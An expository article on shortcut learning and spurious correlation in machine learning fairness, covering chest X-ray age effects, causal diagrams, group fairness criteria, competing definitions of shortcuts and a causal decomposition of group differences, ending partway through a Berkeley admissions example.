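# Defining Shortcut Learning and Spurious Correlation in Machine Learning Fairness

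## Sensitive attributes, causal paths and measures of unfairness

Shortcut learning occurs when a model bases its predictions on an association in its training data that it should not rely on. It becomes a question of fairness when the association involves a sensitive attribute, a personal characteristic such as age, sex or race on which unequal treatment is a concern. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where the question is also hardest because a patient's age or sex is often a real risk factor. For example, breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model with no access to sex would predict it less accurately, but a model that relied on sex too heavily would miss it in men.

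A model that reads chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, might flag older patients more often than younger ones. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that age may change both the risk of the disease and the image. In the public X-ray collection they used, from the US National Institutes of Health, patients with effusion were 51.3 years old on average and patients without it 48.2. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, found a gap of five years in the same collection (51 against 46), but compared effusion patients only with people whose X-rays showed no finding.

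A difference in risk between age groups is a good reason for a model to use age. In an invented example, 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have effusion, and a faint shadow is four times as common in patients with effusion as in those without. Before anyone looks at the image, an older patient's odds of effusion are 1:4. Seeing the shadow multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, a probability of 50%. For a younger patient, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. A model that ignored age would give both patients the same estimate, which would be wrong for each of them.

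But using age can also do harm. If the model flags an image mainly because the skeleton looks old, healthy older patients get false alarms and younger patients with fluid in the chest go home undiagnosed. A higher flag rate among older patients doesn't by itself show whether the model's use of age is harmful.

### Labels, features and representations

The label is the answer the model should give for an image, here "effusion" or "no effusion". A feature is any property of the image that might be relevant to the answer, such as the brightness of a patch or the outline of the diaphragm. Modern image models learn their own features. One part of the network turns the image into a long list of numbers called the internal representation. Another part, the classifier, turns that list into a score. The model flags patients whose score passes a threshold.

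Researchers usually judge the scores by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

An image model can infer a patient's age from the image without being given it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict patients' age group, race and sex from two large sets of chest X-rays. The AUCs for the two sets were 0.92 and 0.93 for telling patients under 60 from older ones, 0.94 and 0.95 for telling white patients from others, and 0.98 and 0.99 for sex. Deleting the age column from the records therefore does little to hide age from a model. The same problem arises with other kinds of data. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that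 many features, each only slightly related to an attribute, together identify it well, so a model that isn't given the attribute can infer it from the other features.

### Causal diagrams

Researchers draw causal diagrams to explain why age and effusion are associated. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Three small patterns of arrows are enough to understand most of what follows.

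A common cause is a variable with arrows to two others, as in effusion ← age → worn spine. Ageing wears the spine, which shows on a chest X-ray, and also raises the risk of effusion. Patients with worn spines therefore have effusion more often, even though neither condition affects the other. This association disappears among patients of the same age.

An intermediate cause lies on the causal path between two variables, as heart failure does in age → heart failure → effusion. Heart failure becomes more common with age and often causes effusion, so age affects effusion partly through heart failure. If a researcher compares only patients whose hearts are in the same condition, the association between age and effusion shrinks, as it would with a common cause, but here the comparison removes part of a real effect of age. Researchers cannot distinguish a common cause from an intermediate one using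 the data alone. They also need to know the direction of causation.

Less obviously, selection into the dataset can also create a correlation between age and disease. Both effusion and age can affect whether a patient has an X-ray (effusion → X-ray ← age). In a hypothetical town, effusion is unrelated to age, and 50 of 1,000 older residents and 50 of 1,000 younger ones have it. Doctors X-ray all of these people. They also X-ray half of the healthy older residents, perhaps before routine operations, but only a tenth of the healthy younger ones. The resulting dataset holds 525 older people, of whom 9.5% have effusion, and 145 younger people, of whom 34% do. This difference comes entirely from who was X-rayed. Recruitment for a study can have a similar result. In PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs for glaucoma research, the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, which, as Sharma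 notes, ties age to the diagnosis by construction.

Jones and Glocker carry such diagrams over to images by splitting the image in two: the structures that the disease produces (X_Z) and the features that carry information about the sensitive attribute (X_A). They count a dataset as unbiased if, for anyone who already knows the disease structures, the attribute features add nothing to the prediction of the label Y:

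P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

The faint shadow example fails this condition because the shadow leaves some doubt, which knowing the age reduces. The condition can fail because the disease is more common in some groups than in others. It also fails if the disease looks different in different groups, or if the people who assign the labels treat the groups differently. Failing the condition is not enough to establish unfairness. Jones and Glocker leave it to an expert in the field to decide, for each causal path, which information a model should keep or discard. They argue that every method of measuring or removing bias assumes some such decision.

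### What "spurious correlation" means in statistics

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, write that such a correlation usually arises from chance or from a third variable that causes both of the others.

The phrase started out narrower. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1897 for a trouble with ratios. Take three measurements X₁, X₂ and X₃ that have nothing to do with one another, and form the ratios X₁/X₃ and X₂/X₃. The ratios share a denominator, so they tend to rise and fall together. Udny Yule works out by how much in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If v stands for a measurement's standard deviation divided by its mean, the correlation between the ratios is approximately

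v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²))

which comes to 0.5 when the three v's are equal. Yule's illustration is a set of measurements of three human bones, which a researcher groups in threes at random. Yule then adds a caution, further on in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*: whether the correlation between the ratios misleads anyone depends on whether the causes at work directly determine the ratios or the raw measurements. So even in this early and rather technical use, a verdict of "spurious" needed a view about causes.

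Pearson also observed that a mixture of unlike groups will show some correlation even if no group shows any by itself, and that this correlation "may properly be called spurious". Judea Pearl reproduces the passage on a UCLA lecture slide, *Pearson's Shock*. A dataset that pools younger and older patients is such a mixture.

Herbert Simon focused on common causes in 1954, asking whether a correlation between two variables persists once a third is included in the analysis. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, restates the idea for language data: a correlation is spurious if a feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the label. In a toy example, reviewers happen to praise pizza and complain about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable review, but swapping the dish in a sentence does not change the opinion expressed. Eisenstein concludes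 that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject matter.

By Simon's standard, the correlation between a worn spine and effusion is spurious, because repairing the spine would not drain the fluid. The correlation between age and effusion is not spurious if age really raises the risk. Calling a correlation spurious in this sense does not settle whether a model may use it, since a worn spine could still predict effusion reliably. Bell and Wang give the example of the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, which correlate spuriously because the phase of the moon affects both, yet a model could predict the tides reasonably well from the light. They found that machine learning researchers seldom apply the causal test and often call a correlation spurious simply because they think the model should not use it.

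### Three criteria of group fairness

Suspicion of a shortcut often begins with a gap between groups, and there are several gaps to choose from. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three. Four rates are enough to state them for a model that either flags a patient or does not:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags.
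- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.
- The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger patients have effusion. The models below are also invented, and each meets a single criterion.

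Independence, or demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Model A meets this criterion because it flags 200 patients in each. Among the older patients, it catches 150 of the 200 with effusion and raises 50 false alarms. Among the younger, it catches 90 of the 100 with effusion and raises 110 false alarms. It therefore misses a quarter of the older patients who need treatment but a tenth of the younger ones. Requiring equal totals is questionable when the disease is truly more common in one group.

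Separation, or equalized odds, requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Model B catches 80% of the effusions in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients in both. In total, it flags 240 older patients and 170 younger ones.

Sufficiency requires that patients with the same prediction be equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no model, this means equal positive and negative predictive values across groups. Model C flags 300 older patients, of whom 165 have effusion, and 100 younger patients, of whom 55 do. In both groups, 55% of flagged patients have effusion and 95% of unflagged patients do not.

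| Older / younger patients | Flagged | TPR | FPR | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (independence) | 20% / 20% | 75% / 90% | 6% / 12% | 75% / 45% | 94% / 99% |
| Model B (separation) | 24% / 17% | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 67% / 47% | 95% / 98% |
| Model C (sufficiency) | 30% / 10% | 83% / 55% | 17% / 5% | 55% / 55% | 95% / 95% |

No better model would bring all the pairs into line. Write p for the share of a group that has the disease. Then

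PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, both above zero, their PPVs depend only on the disease rate p, so groups with different p have different PPVs. Separation therefore conflicts with sufficiency, and Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the two as incompatible except in trivial cases. Separation also conflicts with independence when p differs. The model flags a share of each group equal to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p, and under separation these shares are equal only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model cannot tell the sick from the healthy. Independence and sufficiency conflict too, because groups with equal shares of flagged patients and equal predictive values must have equal rates of disease.

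The best possible risk score, the true probability of disease given everything in the image, satisfies sufficiency. Barocas and colleagues infer that it will generally violate separation when groups differ in their rates of disease and the image leaves some doubt about the diagnosis. This matters for the effusion model because Brown and colleagues, like much medical work, use separation as their main measure of fairness. A model that estimates risk as well as possible can therefore fail their measure. The argument for separation is that it shows who is harmed by a model's mistakes. Publishing error rates by group also gives developers a reason to collect better data for the group with worse results.

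All three criteria are limited because they depend only on a table of attribute, label and prediction, which has eight entries for two groups and yes-or-no labels and predictions. A model that relies on the lungs could produce the same eight numbers as one that relies on the spine, in which case the criteria would not distinguish them.

### Encoding, reliance and unfairness

Three claims about the effusion model are easy to confuse. The first is that the model encodes age, meaning that someone could predict a patient's age from its internal representation. The second is that the model relies on age, meaning that its predictions would change if that information were removed. The third is that the model is unfair because of age, meaning that the gap in error rates would narrow if the model encoded less information about age.

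The claims that a model encodes age, relies on it, uses it as a shortcut, or is unfair each need their own evidence. Brown and colleagues found that models trained only to detect disease still encoded age, but they warn that this does not show that the models used age, let alone that they used it as a shortcut. A model can also rely on age and still treat the groups alike by whichever criterion its users care about. And it can be unfair for reasons unrelated to encoded age, for instance because effusion is harder to see in one group's images.

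Someone who has to decide whether the effusion model uses age as a shortcut therefore has four things to do, in this order:

1. Choose a definition. Age might count as a shortcut whenever its link to the label is not causal, or only if the model fails at another hospital, or only if its errors become unequal.
2. Sort the causal paths into those the model may use and those it may not. The route from age through heart failure may well be acceptable; a pattern that comes from one hospital's habits in ordering X-rays probably is not.
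3. Run the tests that fit the definition. A test of encoding cannot support a verdict of unfairness.
4. Report the verdict with its assumptions: the definition, the causal diagram, the fairness criterion and the patients who served as the comparison group.

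## Choosing a definition of a shortcut

Some features are shortcuts by almost any definition. One neural network learned to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays partly by finding a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians in different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. Bell and Wang use this case to ask what was wrong with the model. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, a rule based on it fails at other hospitals, no doctor would make the diagnosis that way, and the resulting mistakes could harm patients. All four complaints apply to the token, so nobody has to choose between them, but only some may apply to a feature such as a patient's age.

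Bell and Wang also counted how often researchers make each complaint. They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, discarded irrelevant and poor ones, and added 16 widely cited papers, for a total of 287. For each paper, they recorded the reasons it gave against a model using the correlation. Some papers gave more than one.

| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share of the 287 |
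|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Only 12 papers relied on the causal definition that statisticians use. The counts are uncertain because papers often don't define the term precisely, so Bell and Wang had to infer the definition from the researchers' stated motives. The two most common objections also have formal definitions. A third formal definition, excess reliance, compares the model with the best possible classifier and matches none of the rows in the table.

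### Failure to transfer

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also pass the usual test, which uses a random part of the same data that researchers set aside. The network learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

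Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which pictures they work on. An overfitted rule works only on the training pictures. A shortcut also works on new pictures of the same kind, but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures. The intended solution, here the shape, works on all of them. Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right answer, and the researchers concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

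Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, turn failure to transfer into a formula. They split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part helps to predict the label y even for someone who already knows the core part. Once the model is in use, it no longer helps:

Training: P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)

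Deployment: P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core)

A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. The second line is Jones and Glocker's condition for calling a dataset unbiased, applied to the setting where the model will be used.

Tanaka and colleagues could test for shortcuts cleanly because they were predicting how well optimization algorithms will do on a given problem. Some algorithms use only which of two values is larger, so stretching the scale of the values cannot change the algorithms' performance. Stretching did change the model's predictions, though. The model explained 85% of the variation in performance on the original problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching doesn't affect explained 45% on both. Medicine has no equivalent test, because nobody can change a patient's age and be sure that the risk of disease stays the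 same.

Whether age is a shortcut for the effusion model depends on why age and effusion are correlated. If ageing raises the risk of effusion in a way that the image does not fully show, age will add information at a new hospital too, so it is not spurious. If the correlation arose only from how the first hospital chose whom to X-ray, it will disappear at a hospital that selects patients differently, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Real cases may fall in between. If age adds half as much information at the new hospital as at the old one, it is not spurious under the formula, but a model that kept its old weight on age would make avoidable mistakes.

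Anyone who uses this definition has to know where the model will be used and what the data there look like. Bell and Wang criticize researchers for rarely naming the populations they have in mind. Every correlation fails in some conceivable population, so requiring a correlation to hold in all of them would make every correlation spurious. The verdict may also depend on whether the model is tested in another city or on another continent. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test needs a well-defined right answer. If doctors at the new hospital label effusion by a different standard, even a model without shortcuts will do worse there.

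### Irrelevance to the task

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, base their definition on relevance, because even a correlation that holds everywhere may be one that a model should not use. They separate the features that are relevant to solving a task in the intended way from all the others. A correlation between the label and any of the other features is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation is using a shortcut.

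Steinmann and colleagues base their running example on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the birds in the training set appear on the matching background. Steinmann and colleagues describe two ways such correlations arise. They call this one world-induced because waterbirds also appear more often on water outside the dataset. If a photographer had signed all the pictures of waterbirds and none of the landbirds, the correlation between signature and label would be sampling-induced, because it would exist only in the dataset.

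Steinmann and colleagues regard sampling-induced correlations as spurious in general. Whether a world-induced correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be the shortcut. The link between age and effusion can be both world-induced, through the ageing heart, and sampling-induced, through a hospital's habits in ordering X-rays. Steinmann and colleagues also point out that historical bias, a real pattern in the world that people may not want a model to repeat, differs little technically from a world-induced correlation. A correlation can therefore be real, stable and useful for prediction but still count as spurious if whoever sets the task rules it out.

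*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribute as spurious if it is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label. The wording is odd, because Ye and colleagues also explain that models rely on such attributes when they correlate strongly with the label. Steinmann and colleagues reject this definition because a spurious correlation can even be perfect, as it would be with the photographer's signature, so the definition should not depend on the correlation's strength. The objection is sound, and it also means that a weak correlation should not be ruled out. In the US X-ray collection, patients with effusion were only three years older on average than the rest, but that doesn't make age irrelevant.

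To apply the definition, someone has to say which features are relevant, which is easy for some tasks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies models that follow instructions given in words. The instruction determines the task, so a visual cue that merely accompanied it in the training data is irrelevant. A tester can pair the instruction for one task with the cue for another and see which task the model attempts.

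In medical tasks, it is rarely clear which cues are shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions, defines a shortcut as a cue that is "not necessary for the benchmark's intended correct answer" but either goes with the correct option or changes the model's answer. Any finding that a cue makes no clinical difference is provisional until a clinician reviews it. The definition also covers cues that are relevant but not necessary, such as a patient's age when it might help with a diagnosis that a doctor could reach without it.

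Some researchers avoid having to decide whether a correlation is relevant by creating it themselves. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025), a study of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, used training sets with deliberately uneven proportions by sex and race. A correlation that researchers create is irrelevant by construction. They cannot use this method to determine whether a natural correlation between sex and a disease is relevant.

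Bell and Wang doubt that relevance is ever a property of the data. They discuss a photograph of an angler posing with a tench, taken from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a label for the tench and none for the angler. The effusion model has a similar ambiguity. The patient's age looks irrelevant if the label stands for fluid visible in the image, but age matters if the label stands for the patient's chance of having effusion.

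### Excess reliance

A model can be right to use a feature a little and wrong to use it a lot. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measure the excess. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A background that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small bird. In their experiments, the shortcut feature is the more available one and the core feature the more predictive one. They then define

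shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

One way to measure a classifier's reliance on a shortcut is to compare its predictions with those of two simple rules, one that uses only the shortcut feature and one that uses only the core feature. Reliance is higher when the predictions agree more with the shortcut rule and less with the core rule.

Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data, so they can calculate the optimal classifier. Each feature averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the random variation in the two features has a correlation of 0.6. The core feature alone gives the right label 90% of the time, which corresponds to μ_c = 1.28. From this set-up it follows that the optimal classifier weights the features in the ratio

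shortcut weight / core weight = (μ_s − 0.6 μ_c) / (μ_c − 0.6 μ_s)

If the shortcut feature alone is right 85% of the time (μ_s = 1.04), the ratio is about 0.4, and a model would be less accurate if it ignored the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 78% of the time (μ_s = 0.77), the ratio is zero. The shortcut still predicts the label fairly well by itself, but it adds no information beyond the core feature.

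Nonlinear networks, the kind in common use, relied on shortcuts more than an optimal classifier would. When a shortcut was available enough, they relied on it over a core feature that predicted better, and this bias grew with network depth. Linear models were relatively unbiased. In artificial images of a circle and a square, enlarging the circle was enough to make a standard image network rely more on the circle. The researchers also trained networks on samples from Waterbirds in which the bird almost always determined the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier.

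Predictivity and availability are not fully separable, though. In the experiments reported in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label grew.

This definition requires an optimal classifier, which nobody has for real X-rays, so a researcher can at best substitute the most accurate model available. The researcher must also specify the population for which the classifier is optimal. At the hospitals that supplied the pneumonia images, the optimal classifier might well use the metal token, because its position helped to predict the disease. Under this definition, a model that used the token to the same degree would then have no shortcut bias.

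Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, use the name "shortcut bias" for a different quantity. They look at pairs of examples that differ in feature α but share feature β. The score S_α is the share of these pairs to which the model gives matching answers, minus the share whose true labels match. S_β is the same difference for pairs that share α but differ in β. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if S_α is lower than S_β, and

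shortcut bias = (S_β − S_α) / 2

Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that corresponds exactly to the label, so the formula compares the model's answers with the true label. If α is age and β is a core feature, S_α falls whenever the model gives different answers to an older and a younger patient with the same true diagnosis, and S_β rises whenever it gives the same answer to two patients of one age group with different diagnoses. Any kind of mistake can therefore look like reliance on age. A model that flagged nobody would use no feature, yet its bias would be 0.5. Even the best possible model would have a positive bias if the images left some diagnoses in doubt. The formula suits tasks where the input determines the answer, such as reading digits, but not estimating a patient's risk.

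### Human-likeness and harm

Under the human-likeness definition, a model should use only the correlations that a person would use. Bell and Wang object that most psychological evidence about human vision comes from Western, educated and rich societies, and that people elsewhere perceive some things differently. In medicine, developers often hope their models will do better than people anyway. The definition also gives conflicting answers about sensitive attributes. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* notes that people often cannot see a patient's race or sex in a medical image, so a model that infers them does something no radiologist does. But doctors routinely use a patient's age and sex when they know them from the records.

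Judging a correlation by harm requires deciding which harms count. Bell and Wang give the example of an image generator that shows women when asked for a nurse and men when asked for a chief executive. The pictures match who holds these jobs but may still reinforce a stereotype. Brown and colleagues choose a narrower harm that is easier to measure, a gap in error rates that changes with how strongly the model encodes the attribute. A stricter approach requires the prediction to stay the same when only the attribute changes.

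### Birds, hair colour and toxic comments

Researchers often test their methods on different kinds of correlation as if they were one problem. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) covers eight standard benchmarks, including bird photographs, celebrity portraits, chest X-rays and online comments. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies one method to correlations between gender and hair colour, sex and pleural effusion, and sex and Alzheimer's disease. The definitions disagree on which of these correlations are shortcuts.

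The definitions come closest to agreeing on Waterbirds. As *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) explains, its test set deliberately breaks the correlation between bird and background by showing half of each kind of bird on land and half on water. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a conventionally trained network averaged 97.3% accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The background is therefore a shortcut if a shortcut is defined as a feature that fails to transfer. It is also irrelevant if the task is to recognize the bird, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely on it too much. However, the failure to transfer depends on the artificial test set. In ordinary photographs the background would still predict the bird, and a model for a nature reserve might benefit from using it.

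Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and treated gender as the spurious attribute. They describe the correlations in their datasets as ones that do not hold at test time, but this one does. According to the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set and 93% of those in the test set. An ordinary test would therefore not expose a model that used gender, and their model scored 94.8% on average. The weakness appeared only when they scored each combination of gender and hair colour separately and found an accuracy of 41.1% on the worst. For CelebA, a definition based on failure to transfer has to mean failure in a hypothetical population with a different mix of people.

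Gender is clearly a shortcut under the relevance definition, because the hair itself is visible. The optimal classifier might still use gender to some extent. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender could reasonably decide the prediction when a photograph is badly lit. Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm and say that researchers call it spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute.

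With toxic comments, the correlation is stable and using it does harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or not. Early versions of such models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in their test set, about 58% of comments containing the word are toxic.

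Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes bias in Perspective API, a public tool for scoring toxicity. An audit found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were labelled toxic, and that the labels were correct. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable because minority groups are often targets of abuse. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) nevertheless calls the link between toxicity and demographic terms in CivilComments, another collection of online comments, spurious.

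Failure to transfer would not reveal this shortcut, since the correlation persists in new comments. There is better evidence of excess reliance. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms to the training data. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on sentences they had written to test for the bias, and fell only from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary comments. If the model could rely less on these words and still perform almost as well on ordinary comments, it had probably been relying on them more than accuracy required.

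The remedy is incomplete. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found that a later version of Perspective API had less of this bias, but still some. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that the tool scored as toxic, compared with 0.7% of all the texts. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged 34% toxic and 32% false alarms. The rest were unclear, so these figures are rough.

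Who is harmed depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that if the website deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, comments with the word may appear sooner and other comments later. Whether a model has a shortcut under the harm definition can therefore depend on how the model is used.

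| Feature | Failure to transfer | Irrelevance | Excess reliance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background in Waterbirds | Shortcut on the balanced test set | Shortcut if the task is to recognize the bird | Shortcut, as measured | None |
| Gender in CelebA | Not on the ordinary test set | Shortcut | Only beyond what unclear photographs justify | Probably little |
| Identity terms in comments | Not a shortcut | Shortcut if the task is to judge what the comment says | Probably a shortcut | Depends on the use of the scores |

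### Which definition suits a sensitive attribute

Defining a shortcut by its failure to transfer suits a hospital that is about to adopt a model from elsewhere, because the hospital can test for that failure with its own patients. But this definition misses any injustice that stays the same from one dataset to the next. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions to prefer men, and inferred gender from clues such as the names of women's colleges. If recruiters everywhere kept making the same decisions, the tool would transfer perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues accept that only some fairness problems come from shortcut learning.

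The relevance definition can cover the hiring tool, since an employer or a legislator can declare gender irrelevant to the job no matter how well it predicts past decisions. But people who disagree about whether an attribute should count will also disagree about whether it is relevant. Harm is the most direct test when the complaint is about how a group is treated, but a harmful gap between groups may have causes other than the model's use of the attribute.

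Excess reliance is the most defensible definition when the attribute is a real risk factor, because it allows the model to use the attribute to an appropriate degree. Its main weakness is that it depends on the choice of population. The definition based on failure to transfer suggests a way to choose, which is to compare the model with the classifier that would be optimal where the model will be used. A feature that is spurious in the sense of Tanaka and colleagues adds nothing there, so the optimal classifier ignores it, and any reliance on the metal token is excessive. A risk factor such as age still gets whatever weight is appropriate at the new hospital. This combined definition still assumes that the labels are sound. If doctors overlook effusion in one group of patients, the classifier that best predicts their labels will overlook it too.

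Treating any use of a sensitive attribute as a shortcut would be a simpler rule, but it could leave some higher-risk patients without further tests. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) comes close to this rule when it lists gender and race among attributes that correlate with the label without causing it. If ageing raises the risk of effusion, age does not fit that description. In the earlier invented example, patients with a faint shadow on the X-ray had a 50% chance of effusion if they were older and 31% if they were younger. With equal numbers of older and younger patients, a model that could not use age would give both groups a 41% chance. If the hospital ordered further tests only above 45%, the older patients would go home without them.

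A ban on any use of the attribute is also hard to follow. The same anatomy can reveal both age and disease, which Sharma calls overlap, so removing everything that hints at age may also remove signs of disease. The ban makes more sense for a task like predicting hair colour, where the photograph is usually enough to determine the answer and the model loses little by ignoring gender.

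## Splitting a group difference into direct, indirect and spurious effects

A hospital or employer can permit some connections between a sensitive attribute and an outcome and forbid others, rather than ban every use of the attribute. To do so, it needs to know how much of the difference in outcomes between two groups comes through each connection. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, divide this difference into a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect that passes through intermediate causes, and a spurious effect that arises from common causes of the attribute and the outcome. "Spurious" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that this part of the difference is objectionable.

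### The Standard Fairness Model

Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into four groups:

- X is the sensitive attribute, which has two values, x₀ and x₁ (women and men, for example).
- Z contains the common causes, such as age in a study of race. The attribute does not affect them.
- W contains the intermediate variables, such as education, which the attribute may affect.
- Y is the outcome, such as admission to a university or a diagnosis.

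The resulting diagram is called the Standard Fairness Model. The attribute can affect the outcome directly (X → Y) or through the intermediate variables (X → W → Y). The common causes (Z) can affect both the intermediate variables and the outcome. A dashed line between X and Z means that something outside the diagram links them. For instance, race correlates with age and sex in records from a Florida court, and the diagram doesn't specify why. "Common cause" is therefore a slightly loose name for Z, since the real common cause may be an unrecorded historical factor.

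An analyst does not have to know how the variables within Z, or within W, affect one another. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these details do not change the size of the three effects, although putting a variable in the wrong group does.

### Three effects that add up to the gap

The effects compare real people with hypothetical versions of them. Write y(x₁) for a positive outcome in the hypothetical case where the attribute is x₁, and W(x₀) for the values that the intermediate variables take when it is x₀. In a study of admissions with women as x₀ and men as x₁, an analyst can get from the women's admission rate to the men's in three steps:

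1. Start with the women's actual rate, P(y | x₀). Suppose that the university treats their applications as if they came from men, while the women keep their own backgrounds and their own choices of department. The rate becomes P(y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀), and the change is the direct effect.
2. Suppose that the women also choose departments as they would have done as men. The rate becomes P(y(x₁) | x₀), and the further change is the indirect effect.
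3. Replace the women's backgrounds, such as their ages, with the men's. This gives the men's actual rate, P(y | x₁), and the last change is the spurious effect.

Plečko and Bareinboim write the three effects as

DE = P(y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(y(x₀) | x₀)

IE = P(y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(y(x₁) | x₀)

SE = P(y(x₁) | x₀) − P(y(x₁) | x₁)

and the total difference between the groups is

P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀) = DE − IE − SE

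The minus signs appear because IE and SE are measured in reverse, from x₁ to x₀. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the same diagram to language models, keeps these signs, but *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) measures all three effects from the first group to the second. A negative indirect effect in one paper may therefore correspond to a positive one in another.

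The order of the steps can also matter. If the choice of department affects men's chances more than women's, taking step 2 before step 1 gives different direct and indirect effects. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the effects from the two orders.

### Berkeley admissions

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate than women. Plečko and Bareinboim put the gap at 14 percentage points. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives rates of 44% for men and 34% for women, a gap of 10 points. It also reports that men and women were admitted at roughly the same rate within each department.

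Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the 14-point gap with a simple model. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, and everyone else applies to arts and humanities. The science departments admit 80% of their applicants and the arts departments 10%, regardless of gender. The university therefore admits 45% of the women (half of 80% plus half of 10%) and 59% of the men.

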